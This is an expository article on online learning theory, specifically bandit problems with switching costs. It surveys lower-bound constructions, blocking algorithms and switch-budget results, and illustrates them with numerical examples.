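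Over a million rounds, the learner needs only about 100 switches to find the better arm if the gap between the arms is 0.1. If the gap is 0.001, ignoring it adds at most 1,000 to the total loss. But with a gap of 0.01, the learner needs about 10,000 switches to find the better arm, and it may lose 10,000 if it doesn't. In general, for a gap of Δ over T rounds, the switching penalty equals the possible loss from not finding the better arm when 1/Δ² = ΔT. This gives Δ = T^(−1/3) and a loss of T^(2/3) either way.

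When switching is free, each reading costs only about Δ instead of a whole unit, and the same balance gives the familiar √T.

The argument assumes that the learner gains information only when it switches. This is false in many environments, because a learner can average one arm's losses over a long stretch and compare that with the average from a long stretch on another arm. Proving the lower bound requires constructing losses that make this comparison nearly useless.

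### A level that all the arms share

In the hard table, all arms share a random level that changes from round to round. One arm, which the adversary picks at random at the start, always has a loss Δ below this level, and every other arm has a loss equal to it:

ℓ_t(i) = 1/2 + W_t − Δ if i is the best arm, and 1/2 + W_t otherwise.

Here W_t is a random quantity that does not depend on the arm. The same arm is best by the same amount in every round, so the difficulty does not come from changes in which arm is best.

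In the office example, the level could be the overall traffic on the network. If the office has used only route A and its recent losses average 0.45, A may be the good route if the level is 0.46, or an ordinary route if the level is 0.45. If the office moves to route B and the loss rises to 0.47, B may be worse, or traffic may have grown overnight. The office can average out the changes in traffic only by moving between the routes repeatedly.

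The noise is common to all arms, as in Gerchinovitz and Lattimore's lower bound without switching costs, so it would not prevent a learner with full information from identifying the best arm. Their noise was drawn independently in each round, but with switching costs, the noise in one round has to depend on the noise in earlier rounds.

A year before the 2014 theorem, *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, used a simple random walk for this purpose. The level in each round is the previous level plus a new Gaussian step with standard deviation 1. When the learner stays on an arm, the gap cancels from the difference between consecutive losses, leaving only the random step, which looks the same on the good arm as on the bad one. With two arms and a gap of T^(−1/3), the paper proved that some sequence of losses forces an expected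 regret of at least T^(2/3)/40.

However, a walk with steps of this size typically ends about √T from where it began. After a million rounds, that is about 1,000, whereas the standard bandit problem allows only losses between 0 and 1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that the known upper bounds still hold in their relaxed model, up to logarithmic factors, so the comparison with free switching was fair. But the higher rate could still have been due to the unbounded losses, and the researchers left the bounded case as an open problem.

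### Two simple designs that fail

Making the steps of the simple random walk smaller can keep its level bounded, but the resulting lower bound is too weak to prove anything new. For the level to stay in an interval of length 1 for a million rounds, the steps can't be much larger than 0.001, and noise this small can hide only a very small gap. If the steps have standard deviation σ, the learner needs about σ²/Δ² switches to detect a gap of Δ. With σ = 0.001 and Δ = 0.0001, the learner can either make about 100 switches to detect the gap or miss it and suffer a regret of up to ΔT = 100. Even without switching costs, the learner already faces a regret of about 1,000.

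The opposite design draws the level independently in every round, so it stays in range even if the noise is fairly large. But the learner can then use an arm's average loss to estimate how far its expected loss is below 1/2. It can play arm 1 for about σ²/Δ² rounds, then arm 2 for the same number, and so on, and identify the best arm after K − 1 switches.

The simple random walk drifts too far, and independent noise gives too much information to a learner that stays on one arm, so Dekel and colleagues needed a process that avoided both problems.

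### The multi-scale random walk

The proof gives each round a parent, an earlier round. A round's level is its parent's level plus a new random step. The parent's number is the round's number in binary with the last 1 changed to a 0. Round 6 is 110 in binary, so its parent is 100, or round 4. Round 0 stands for the starting level, where W is 0.

For seven rounds, with ξ_t as the new step in round t, the walk is as follows.

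| Round | Binary | Parent | W_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | 0 | ξ_1 |
| 2 | 010 | 0 | ξ_2 |
| 3 | 011 | 2 | ξ_2 + ξ_3 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | ξ_4 |
| 5 | 101 | 4 | ξ_4 + ξ_5 |
| 6 | 110 | 4 | ξ_4 + ξ_6 |
| 7 | 111 | 6 | ξ_4 + ξ_6 + ξ_7 |

The level in round 7 is the sum of three steps, whereas a simple random walk would add seven. The number of steps equals the number of 1s in the round number's binary form, so it is never more than 20 in a million rounds. Dekel and colleagues call the largest number of steps the depth of the process. For a million rounds, their proof uses steps with a standard deviation of about 0.0056, so the level has a standard deviation of at most 0.025 in any round. A simple random walk with the same steps would reach 5.6.

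The learner still gets little information from staying on one arm. Suppose it plays arm A in rounds 1 to 4 and arm B in rounds 5 to 7, and one of these is the best arm. Round 4 is the parent of both round 5 and round 6, so the loss in each of these rounds differs from the loss in round 4 by a random step plus or minus the gap. This gives the learner two noisy measurements of the gap. The parent of round 7 is round 6, when the learner was already on B, so the gap cancels and the learner sees only a random step.

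One switch has therefore produced two readings. The width of the process is the largest number of readings a single switch can produce. For the multi-scale walk, the width is at most log₂ T + 1, or about 20 for a million rounds, and the depth is also logarithmic in T. A simple random walk has width 1 and depth T, while independent noise has depth 1 and width T because every round has the known starting level as its parent.

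The starting level gives the learner some information without a switch. Rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and every later power of two have round 0 as their parent, so the learner can compare its losses in these rounds with a known level. Only 20 of the first million rounds are of this kind. The proof accounts for this information by counting the learner's first choice of arm as a switch.

### How switches limit the evidence

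A lower bound must hold for every learner, including randomised ones. Dekel and colleagues draw the table of losses at random, as above, and show that every deterministic learner has high regret on average over the draw. A randomised learner is a random choice among deterministic ones, so its average regret is also high. At least one table must then give that learner regret at least as high as this average. This argument is the easy direction of Yao's minimax principle.

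The next step is to measure how much evidence the learner can collect about a particular arm i, by comparing the table in which arm i is best with an imaginary table in which all arms have the same loss. Round t helps to tell the tables apart only if the learner plays arm i in exactly one of round t and its parent round. The difference between the two losses then has an average of plus or minus Δ instead of 0, with noise of size σ. The gap cancels if the learner plays arm i in both rounds, and never appears if it plays other arms in both.

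The proof adds up this evidence using relative entropy, a standard measure of how easily observations distinguish two probability distributions. Each informative round contributes Δ²/(2σ²), and every other round contributes nothing. An informative round requires at least one switch to or from arm i since its parent round. As a single switch can produce at most w readings, where w is the width, the total is at most

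w × M_i × Δ²/(2σ²),

where M_i is the expected number of switches to or from arm i in the imaginary table.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on what the learner can do. The probability of any event that depends on its observations, such as playing arm i in a particular round, differs between the two tables by at most

(Δ/2σ) × √(w × M_i).

A learner that rarely switches must therefore behave in almost the same way whether or not arm i is the best arm.

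The rate depends on the number of arms, K, because each switch involves only two of them. If the learner makes M switches, each arm takes part in 2M/K of them on average. Ignoring logarithms, the learner therefore needs about K/Δ² switches, rather than 1/Δ², to find the best arm. Setting K/Δ² equal to ΔT gives Δ = (K/T)^(1/3) and the rate K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

### Paying for switches or for ignorance

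In the imaginary table, no arm is best. The learner divides T rounds among K arms, so each arm gets T/K rounds on average. When there is a best arm but the evidence is too weak to change the learner's behaviour much, the learner plays that arm in only slightly more than T/K rounds on average. With two or more arms, it therefore misses the best arm in about half of all rounds or more and loses Δ each time. To reduce this loss, it has to switch more often, and each switch adds one unit to its total loss.

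The proof by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues for two arms shows the trade-off most clearly. If M is the expected number of switches, the expected regret on their random table is at least

M/2 − (Δ²T/8) × √M + ΔT/8.

The first term is the switching cost, the middle term is the most that information from switching can save, and the last is the loss from ignorance. With a million rounds and a gap of 0.01, the expression becomes M/2 − 12.5√M + 1,250. It equals 1,250 for a learner that never switches, falls to its minimum of about 1,170 at 156 switches, and rises to 5,000 at 10,000 switches. Because the switching cost grows like M and the savings grow only like √M, a few switches help slightly, but many switches add more loss than they save.

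The bound for K arms and bounded losses has the same form, but Dekel and colleagues had to deal with two complications. One is that the evidence bound uses the number of switches the learner makes on the imaginary table, and it could make fewer on the real one. They therefore first consider learners that make at most ΔT switches. Any other learner can be modified to stop switching once it reaches that number. Staying on the wrong arm adds at most Δ per round to its loss, so this change adds at most ΔT to its regret. Its switching costs have already reached about that much, so the change at most doubles its regret.

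The multi-scale walk could also push losses outside the allowed range of 0 to 1, since Gaussian steps are unbounded. With the proof's choice of σ, all losses stay in this range with probability at least 5/6. Ignoring the loss tables that leave this range lowers the bound by at most ΔT/6, which is small enough to keep the rate.

The final lower bound on expected regret is K^(1/3) T^(2/3) / (100 log₂ T). Its constant is so small that for four arms and a million rounds the bound is only about 8, whereas the older lower bound of (1/20)√(KT), which also holds with switching costs, is 100. The new bound exceeds the older one only after about 10^15 rounds. The theorem is strong evidence about how regret grows with the horizon, but it does not measure how much a practical learner would lose to switching costs over a few thousand rounds.

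In *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026) adapted the multi-scale walk to learners that also see the losses of some arms they don't play. Their mathematical results include the T^(2/3) rate for ordinary bandit feedback as a special case. They have formalised these results in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer.

### Other switching costs and losses of 0 or 1

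The proof also works if each switch costs c instead of one unit. The adversary then uses a gap of about (cK/T)^(1/3), and the minimax regret is of order (cK)^(1/3) T^(2/3), again up to logarithms. A switching cost eight times as high doubles the regret. If an office's equipment becomes more expensive to reconfigure, the total cost rises more slowly than the price of each change, because a good learner switches less and accepts more loss from knowing less about its options.

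A very low switching cost has no effect on the rate. If c is below √(K/T), even a learner that switches in every round has a total switching cost below √(KT), which is no more than its usual regret. For four arms and a million rounds, this threshold is 0.002. When c reaches T/K, or 250,000 in this example, the rate reaches T. In the worst case, a learner then does about as well as possible by picking one arm and keeping it.

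Dekel and colleagues showed that the proof also works when every loss is 0 or 1, as when a transfer either arrives on time or does not, so the adversary does not need to set losses to many decimal places. In each round, the adversary replaces each arm's loss with the result of a biased coin toss, whose probability of giving 1 equals the original loss. The best arm is still better by Δ on average, and the learner's observations only become noisier.

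### Why low regret can force constant switching

The theorem also applies to algorithms that ignore switching costs. Suppose an algorithm's regret, not counting switches, is at most √T on every table, and it never makes more than M switches. If each switch costs c, its regret including switching costs is at most √T + cM. By the result for general costs, that regret is at least c^(1/3) T^(2/3) on some table, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of arms.

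This must hold for any c, including c = √T/M, which makes the upper limit 2√T and the lower limit T^(5/6) / M^(1/3). Rearranging gives M ≥ T/8. Any algorithm with regret of order √T on every table can therefore be forced to switch a number of times proportional to T, up to logarithmic factors.

Exp3 is such an algorithm. It switches constantly between nearly equal routes, and no algorithm with the same guarantee can switch rarely on every table. When one arm is clearly better, though, Exp3 does switch rarely.

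An algorithm with a weaker regret guarantee can switch less often. Dekel and colleagues prove that regret of order T^α requires about T^(2(1−α)) switches in the worst case. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, an algorithm with regret of order T^0.6, or about 4,000, may need about 63,000 switches, while one with regret of order T^(2/3), or 10,000, may need 10,000.

*Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2018) works out this trade-off for any number of arms. Switches are free, but the learner can make at most M of them. The minimax regret is of order T√(K/M), up to logarithmic factors, and never more than T. The lower bound follows from the same argument with a well-chosen cost per switch. The paper also gives a direct proof using the multi-scale walk, in which the adversary widens the gap to about √(K/M), the largest gap that a learner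 limited to M switches cannot reliably detect.

A bandit learner benefits from additional switches all the way up to T. Its regret scales as T√(K/M), where M is the number of switches, so quadrupling M halves the regret, whether the learner starts from 100 switches or 100,000. If M is capped at a fixed number, regret grows linearly with T.

### Independent payoffs need very few switches

None of this holds if each arm's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The learner can then learn just as much about an arm from consecutive rounds as from the same number of rounds spread over the whole horizon. It can measure route A in January and route B in March and compare the averages, because no shared level could have shifted in between.

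Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2013 that, for a fixed number of arms, a learner in this setting needs only about log log T switches to get regret close to √T. This number grows extremely slowly, from about 2.6 for a million rounds to 3.3 for a trillion. In *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019), Simchi-Levi and Xu proved that on the order of K log log T switches are both sufficient and necessary for regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

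Their simpler algorithm divides the horizon into a few long periods in advance. In each period except the last, it plays every remaining arm for one unbroken stretch, then compares confidence intervals for the arms' average rewards and drops any arm whose interval lies entirely below another arm's. If the arm it played last has not been dropped, it starts the next period with that arm, which saves a switch. In the last period, it plays only the arm with the highest average reward.

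With four arms, a million rounds and a limit of four switches, there are two periods. The learner first plays each arm for about 4,000 consecutive rounds, which takes three switches. It then uses the fourth switch, if necessary, to move to the best arm and stays there for the remaining 984,000 rounds. Its regret is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithms. With fewer than K switches, regret grows in proportion to T, because the learner can't try every arm and then return to the best one.

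Three more switches allow another period of measurement, so the learner can shorten the first period, drop the clearly bad arms early, and use the longer second period only for arms that are hard to tell apart. This reduces the regret to the order of K^(3/7) T^(4/7), and a further three switches reduce it to K^(7/15) T^(8/15). For a fixed number of arms, the exponent on T changes only when the learner has enough switches for another full round of measurements, so one or two extra switches may not improve the rate.

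The following table shows the regret for four arms and a million rounds, using Simchi-Levi and Xu's rates for independent payoffs and Altschuler and Talwar's rates for adversarial losses. The figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so they show only the scale of the regret.

| Most switches allowed | Regret with independent payoffs | Regret with adversarial losses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15,900 | 1,000,000 |
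| 7 | 4,900 | 760,000 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 630,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Adversarial bandits and bandits with independent payoffs have the same worst-case regret rate, √(KT), when switches are unlimited. They differ only when switches are limited or penalized. Even small swings in the adversary's payoffs can produce this difference. In the multi-scale walk for four arms and a million rounds, the payoff level shared by all arms has a standard deviation of at most 0.025, but the gap between the best arm and the others is only about 0.00009. Long averages taken at different times can therefore differ by far more than the gap, so the learner has to compare arms close together in time. It needs about 15,900 switches to reach a regret of about 15,900, whereas four are enough when payoffs are independent.

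## Algorithms that switch rarely

Any bandit algorithm will switch rarely if it plays each arm it draws for many rounds in a row, and this change is enough to come close to the 2014 lower bound.

### Playing one arm for a whole block

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, described this method, known as blocking or mini-batching, as a wrapper around an existing algorithm. The wrapper divides the horizon into blocks of B rounds. At the start of each block, the existing algorithm draws an arm, and the learner plays that arm for all B rounds. The algorithm updates only at the end of the block, when it receives the average loss over the block and treats it as the loss of a single round.

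The algorithm inside therefore plays an ordinary bandit game with T/B rounds and losses between 0 and 1. If it is Tsallis-INF, its regret in that game is of order √(KT/B). Each unit of average loss stands for B units of actual loss, so the learner's regret is of order B × √(KT/B), which equals √(KTB). The benchmark stays the same, because an arm's block totals add up to its total loss over the horizon. The learner changes arms only between blocks, so it makes fewer than T/B switches. With a switching cost of one unit, its regret including switching costs is of order

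√(KTB) + T/B.

Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. The two are equal when B = (T/K)^(1/3), and each is then K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With eight arms and a million rounds, T/K is 125,000 and its cube root is 50, so the learner plays 20,000 blocks of 50 rounds. Ignoring constants, its regret is 20,000 and it makes up to 20,000 switches, for a total near 40,000. A learner that picked arms uniformly at random every round would switch about 875,000 times. The table below repeats the calculation for other block lengths.

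| Block length | Regret without switching costs | Most switches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,800 | 1,000,000 | 1,003,000 |
| 10 | 8,900 | 100,000 | 109,000 |
| 50 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| 1,000 | 89,000 | 1,000 | 90,000 |

The lowest total is about 37,800, at a block length of 79, so the learner loses little by making the two terms equal. If each switch costs c units, the block length that makes them equal is c^(2/3) (T/K)^(1/3). When c = 8, the blocks in this example grow from 50 rounds to 200.

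Arora and colleagues put Exp3 inside the wrapper, which left an extra factor of (ln K)^(1/3) in the bound. Altschuler and Talwar removed this factor by replacing Exp3 with an algorithm whose regret bound has no logarithmic factor.

### What blocking gives up

A blocking learner reacts slowly. If the office's route becomes congested in the second round of a 50-round block, the office still takes it for the rest of the block.

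The learner also makes fewer independent draws, so its loss estimates are noisier. Suppose a learner picks an arm with probability 1/8, and the arm has a loss of 1 in every round of a 50-round block. If the learner draws afresh in each round, it adds up 50 independent estimates, each with a variance of 7, so its estimate of the arm's total loss has a variance of 350. A blocking learner draws only once, so its estimate is 400 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 17,500. That is 50 times as high, and because regret grows with the square root of the variance, regret is about seven times as high, which accounts for the rise from 2,800 to 20,000 in the table.

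*Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) isolates the effect of slow reaction by studying a learner that may play a different arm in every round but can use what it has seen only at the end of each batch. With N batches fixed in advance, the best achievable regret is of order √(T(K + T/N)), up to logarithmic factors. For 20,000 batches of 50 rounds, this is about 7,600. Most of the increase in regret to 20,000 therefore comes from playing a single arm throughout each block, and the rest comes from slow reaction.

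A learner may be able to update only at irregular intervals, after batches of rounds that vary in length. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) showed that the best achievable regret then depends on the square root of the sum of the squared batch lengths, so one long batch is more harmful than many short ones. If one million rounds are divided into 20,000 batches of 50, this square root is about 7,100. If they are divided into 990,000 single rounds and one batch of 10,000, it is about 10,000, even though the learner can update after almost every round. The learner can achieve the best regret rate without knowing the batch lengths in advance.

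### Growing blocks for losses that may be random

Long blocks are unnecessary if losses are independent draws from fixed distributions. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) showed that a learner can update only about ln T times and still have regret that grows logarithmically in T, up to further logarithmic factors. Its algorithm, like Simchi-Levi and Xu's, drops arms that look clearly worse. This is risky against an adversary, which can make the best arm look bad early so that the learner drops it for good.

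*An Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits with Switching Costs* (Rouyer, Seldin and Cesa-Bianchi, 2021) introduces Tsallis-Switch, a single algorithm for both cases. It runs Tsallis-INF over blocks of rounds that grow with time. The n-th block lasts 1.5c√(n/K) rounds, rounded up, where c is the switching cost and K is the number of arms. With eight arms and a switching cost of one unit, the first three blocks are single rounds, the 10,000th has 54 rounds, and the last one before a million rounds, roughly the 20,000th, has about 75. Because the blocks grow, the learner doesn't need to know the horizon T. If c is below about √(K/T), every block is a single round and the algorithm is essentially Tsallis-INF.

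Against an oblivious adversary, the pseudo-regret including switching costs is at most 5.25(cK)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + 6.4√(KT), plus smaller terms. For K = 8 arms, T = 1,000,000 rounds and a switching cost of c = 1, the two main terms add up to about 123,000.

The second guarantee applies when one arm is best and the average gap Δ_i between it and each other arm i stays constant. The losses of all arms may still drift together. The bound is then of order

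((cK)^(2/3) T^(1/3) + ln T) × Σ 1/Δ_i,

so regret grows like T^(1/3) instead of T^(2/3). The proof extends the argument for Tsallis-INF, in which the regret bounds itself. Every switch leaves or enters an inferior arm, so the proof can count switching costs together with the losses from playing such arms. In block n, the main part of this combined cost is at most of order c√K/(Δ_i √n) for each inferior arm i. Adding this up over about K^(1/3) (T/c)^(2/3) blocks gives the T^(1/3) term.

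Rouyer and colleagues also let the switching cost change during play, as when a supplier charges more for each reconfiguration. If the cost in block n is n^α and the gaps stay constant, regret stays sublinear if α is below 1.5.

### Waiting to see whether blocks are necessary

The T^(1/3) rate was not known to be the best possible in 2021, and *Better Best of Both Worlds Bounds for Bandits with Switching Costs* (Amir, Azov and colleagues, 2022) improved it with a simpler method. The learner starts with ordinary Tsallis-INF, without blocks, and counts its switches. When the count reaches K^(1/3) (T/c)^(2/3), it restarts Tsallis-INF with blocks of fixed length and uses them until the end. With eight arms (K), a million rounds (T) and a unit switching cost (c), it starts using blocks after 20,000 switches.

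A learner can count its switches to tell whether blocks are necessary, even though it cannot observe its regret. If one arm is best by a constant gap, the learner makes at most about two switches for each round it spends on an inferior arm. Each of those rounds adds at least Δ_min, the smallest gap, to its regret, so the number of switches is at most about 2/Δ_min times the regret. For two arms with a gap of Δ, Tsallis-INF has a regret of order ln T/Δ, so it makes on the order of ln T/Δ² switches. A much higher count means that the losses do not follow this pattern or that the gap is very small, and in both cases the guarantee for blocking is good enough.

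Changing over late does not add much regret. Amir and colleagues prove that the block phase has regret, including switching costs, of at most 11(cK)^(1/3) T^(2/3), which is at most 11 times the switching costs the learner has already incurred when it changes over.

The following table compares the rates for two arms and a unit switching cost.

| Algorithm | Adversarial losses | Constant gap Δ |
|---|---|---|
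| Tsallis-Switch | T^(2/3) | T^(1/3)/Δ |
| Amir and colleagues | T^(2/3) | the smaller of ln T/Δ² and T^(2/3) |

Ignoring constants, with a gap of 0.5 over a million rounds, the earlier rate is 200 and the new rate is 55. Over a billion rounds, they are 2,000 and 83. With a gap of 0.01 and a million rounds, both are 10,000. For more than two arms, the new rate is (c ln T/Δ_min + ln T) × Σ 1/Δ_i, again capped at (cK)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

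Amir and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with the T^(2/3) guarantee against an adversary has regret of at least the smaller of 1/Δ² and T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, on some table with a constant gap. Their algorithm is therefore close to optimal for two arms. The hard table uses the drifting level from the 2014 proof, so the bound doesn't cover independent draws, where a specialised algorithm can achieve ln T/Δ. They left open whether a single algorithm can match that rate on independent draws and keep the T^(2/3) guarantee against an adversary.

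The improved guarantees for a constant gap all require a single best arm, because a learner may keep switching between two arms that tie for best and incur the switching cost each time.

### A fixed budget of switches

Sometimes the learner faces a strict limit on switches instead of a penalty for each one. Simchi-Levi and Xu give the example of sellers who can't change their prices often. Another example is a ride-hailing platform testing different pay rules, since drivers have to adjust their schedules each time the rule changes.

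If the learner may switch at most M times, blocking divides the horizon into M blocks of T/M rounds and plays one arm in each, so the learner never exceeds the limit. An algorithm that only keeps the average number of switches below M could exceed it in an unlucky run. Substituting the block length T/M for B in √(KTB) gives a regret of T√(K/M), so blocking achieves the minimax rate for limited switching, up to logarithmic factors.

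Altschuler and Talwar also showed that limiting the number of switches is equivalent, again up to logarithmic factors, to charging for each switch. A limit of M switches corresponds to a cost of T√K/M^(3/2) per switch, at which M switches add as much to the total as the remaining regret does. The following table gives both the limit and the cost for eight arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

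| Most switches allowed | Block length | Regret | Equivalent cost per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 283,000 | 2,800 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 89,000 | 89 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 8,900 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2,800 | 0.003 |

An office should plan for about 1,000 route changes if it loses 89 units with each one, and about 20,000 if it loses only one unit each time.

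Very small switching budgets make learning impossible. Suppose one arm, chosen at random, always has loss 0 and all others always have loss 1. A learner that can try at most half of the arms has at least an even chance of never finding the good one, so its expected regret is at least T/2.

The switching cost may also depend on which two arms are involved, as when two routes share most of their equipment and a third shares none. Simchi-Levi and Xu studied this case for independent payoffs. The learner has to try every arm, so the order in which it tries them affects the total switching cost, and the problem is related to finding the shortest path that visits every point of a network once.

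### Simple blocking is not optimal

Blocking gave an upper bound of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), while the lower bound of Dekel and colleagues was smaller by a factor of log T. Rouyer and colleagues stated that Tsallis-Switch matched the lower bound up to a constant factor, but their argument omitted the log T factor. In June 2026, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues still gave the rate only up to logarithmic factors.

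In November 2026, Gan proved that the minimax regret with a unit switching cost is of order

K^(1/3) T^(2/3) / ln^(2/3)(2 + T/K),

or T if that is smaller. This disproved the claim that Tsallis-Switch is optimal within constants. The new rate is lower than that of simple blocking by a factor of ln^(2/3)(2 + T/K), which is about 5.2 for eight arms and a million rounds. Ignoring constants, the rate falls from 20,000 to about 3,900.

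Gan's theorem settles how regret grows with the horizon, but its constants are too large for the result to matter in practice. The upper bound is 310 times the rate, or about 1.2 million in this example, which is more than the learner could lose by playing one arm throughout. The proof has the learner play a single arm whenever T/K is below e^12, or about 163,000, as it is here. Gan's bound becomes smaller than the one for Tsallis-Switch only when T/K exceeds roughly 10^197, so Tsallis-Switch still has the better guarantee at any realistic horizon. Gan's algorithm may perform much better than its bound, but Gan reports no simulations.

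### Comparing two arms around a random switch

An ordinary block gives every round equal weight. When all arms share a drifting level, as in the 2014 proof, losses observed just before and after a switch are much more informative than losses far from it, because the level has had little time to change. Gan's learner therefore switches between two arms inside a block and gives more weight to the rounds next to the switch.

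In the simplest version, the learner picks a random round U in a block of B rounds, where B is a power of two. It plays one arm for the half-block that starts at U and the other arm for the remaining half. It treats the block as a circle, so a stretch that runs past the end continues at the beginning. The learner then compares the two arms at scales s = 1, 2, 4 and higher powers of two, up to about √B/2. At scale s, it takes the average loss over the s rounds starting at U minus the average loss over the s rounds before U.

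The random time makes these comparisons unbiased. If the switch always came in the middle of a block, a bad arm could have low losses in exactly the rounds next to it. With a random time on a circle, every round is equally likely to be next to the switch, so at every scale the expected difference equals the average difference between the two arms over the whole block.

The learner averages the comparisons, weighting each scale equally. Every comparison includes the rounds next to the switch, but only the wider comparisons include more distant rounds. A block of 1,024 rounds has five scales: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The following table shows each round's share of the total weight on one side of the switch.

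| Distance from the switch | Weight of each round |
|---|---|
| Nearest round | 38.8% |
| 2nd | 18.8% |
| 3rd and 4th | 8.8% |
| 5th to 8th | 3.8% |
| 9th to 16th | 1.3% |
| Further away | 0 |

Only 32 of the 1,024 rounds count towards the estimate.

Using several scales reduces the noise from the shared level. Suppose overall traffic rises and falls in a regular cycle. The cycle hardly affects comparisons over much shorter windows, because traffic is nearly the same on both sides of the switch, and it averages out over much longer ones. It badly disturbs only comparisons over windows of about its own length. Adding up J scales multiplies the true difference by J, while Gan proves that the noise from any one cycle stays below a fixed limit. Dividing the sum by J therefore reduces the variance due to the shared level by a factor of order J², where J is about half of log₂ B.

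This lowers the regret from order √(KTB) to order √(KTB)/ln B, while the switching cost remains of order T/B, so the learner can use longer blocks. The two terms are now equal when B is about (T/K)^(1/3) ln^(2/3)(T/K), which gives the total the new rate. In the example with eight arms, ignoring constants, the blocks grow from 50 rounds to about 260.

The full algorithm adjusts both which arms it plays in a block and how long it plays each one, because splitting every block equally between two arms would waste many rounds on bad arms. It draws one arm from the probabilities p assigned by Tsallis regularisation. It draws the other from an equal mixture of p and the uniform distribution, so that weak arms still enter some comparisons. It then divides the block so that each arm's overall share of rounds matches p, apart from rounding.

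Suppose two arms have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the mixture gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The learner draws the first arm twice with probability 0.63 and plays it for the whole block. With probability 0.34 it draws two different arms and gives the first about 79 per cent of the block, so the first arm's overall share is 0.63 + 0.34 × 0.79, or about 0.9. When both draws give the same arm, the learner has no comparison to make and leaves its estimates unchanged.

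### How detours cancel correlation

Holding the same arms through a block creates a second source of variance. If one arm is worse than the other in both round 10 and round 12, the two differences shift the estimate in the same direction, and the variance includes their product. Averaged over the pairs of arms the learner might draw, this product becomes the covariance between the arms' losses in rounds 10 and 12. The covariance is positive when arms that do badly in one round tend to do badly in the other.

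Gan offsets this term by changing which arms the learner plays. In each block, the learner picks one round at random. If that round has no weight in the comparison, the learner makes a detour after it with probability equal to the loss it just observed. On a detour, it draws a new arm from p, plays it briefly, and then returns to the original plan.

Suppose two arms each have probability 1/2. One has loss 1 in both of two rounds, and the other has loss 0 in both. Without a detour, the expected loss in the second round is 0.5. With a detour, a learner on the bad arm draws again and has an expected loss of 0.5, while a learner on the good arm stays and has loss 0, so the expected loss falls to 0.25. This reduction of 0.25 equals the covariance between the losses in the two rounds. If the arms instead swap losses in the second round, the covariance is −0.25 and the detour raises the expected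 loss by 0.25, but the negative covariance also lowers the variance of the estimate.

The learner draws the detour's length from a distribution chosen so that the covariance terms from the detour and from the estimate cancel exactly in the regret bound, leaving at most a constant for each block. For a block of 1,024 rounds, the length drawn averages about 1.4 rounds and never exceeds 15. A detour must end before the next round that counts towards the comparison and before the next planned change of arm, so it never affects the estimate. It adds at most two switches, and the learner makes at most five per block, counting the planned changes and the move to the next block.

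### The matching lower bound

The lower-bound proof adapts the multi-scale random walk of Dekel and colleagues. This walk links rounds that are a power of two apart, which also inspired the scales in the algorithm. Gan makes the random steps larger so they can hide a larger gap between the arms.

The 2014 proof needed the level to stay within its allowed range in all rounds at once, which required steps with a standard deviation of order 1/log T. Gan allows the level to leave the range in some rounds and sets any loss below 0 to 0 and any loss above 1 to 1. This can shrink the gap between the best arm and the others, but on average by no more than about 8 per cent in any round. The standard deviation of the steps can then be of order 1/√(log(T/K)). For eight arms and a million rounds, it rises from 0.0056 to about 0.030.

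The walk has d scales, where d is about log₂(T/K). As in the 2014 proof, a switch provides at most d readings of the gap Δ, each giving evidence proportional to Δ²/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of a step. Since σ² is now of order 1/d, a switch provides evidence of order d²Δ². Balancing K/(d²Δ²) switches against a loss of ΔT, as before, gives a regret of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3)/d^(2/3), which matches the algorithm. The 2014 proof used smaller steps, so a switch could provide evidence of order (log T)³Δ², which is why the older bound was lower than K^(1/3) T^(2/3) by a full factor of log T.

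Gan also divides the horizon into K equal parts and starts an independent walk in each. The logarithm then depends on T/K instead of T, which matters when the number of arms is close to the number of rounds. Each restart gives the learner a known level to compare with, but together the restarts provide only about as much evidence as K/2 additional switches.

The lower bound is 1/200 of the rate, so the proved upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 62,000. For eight arms and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 19, which is less than the 141 given by the bound for free switching.

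## What the learner must observe for switching to stay cheap

If the network operator publishes the transfer times of all four routes every evening, the office has full information. The minimax regret is then of order √(T ln K), with or without a switching cost of one unit.

According to Dekel and colleagues, the algorithms Follow the Lazy Leader and Shrinking Dartboard both reach this rate. Both use the fact that, against an oblivious adversary, the expected loss in a round depends only on the probability of playing each arm in that round. The number of switches, however, depends on how the draws in neighbouring rounds are linked. A learner can therefore copy the probabilities of a good algorithm and link its draws so that it rarely switches arms.

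Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler show in *Regret Minimization for Online Buffering Problems Using the Weighted Majority Algorithm* that drawing a new strategy at random in every round can be expensive even when switching carries no fee. In their example, a buyer has a tank that holds one unit of fuel and uses a quarter of a unit in each step, while the price alternates between 0 and 1. In every cycle of four steps, one strategy fills the tank in the first step and the other in the third. Fuel is free in both steps, so neither strategy ever pays. A learner that tosses a coin between them in each step has a 1/16 probability of missing every chance to fill up for two cycles in a row, and it must then buy half a unit at the high price in the second cycle. Its expected cost is therefore at least 1/32 per cycle, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

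### Keeping the probabilities while rarely moving

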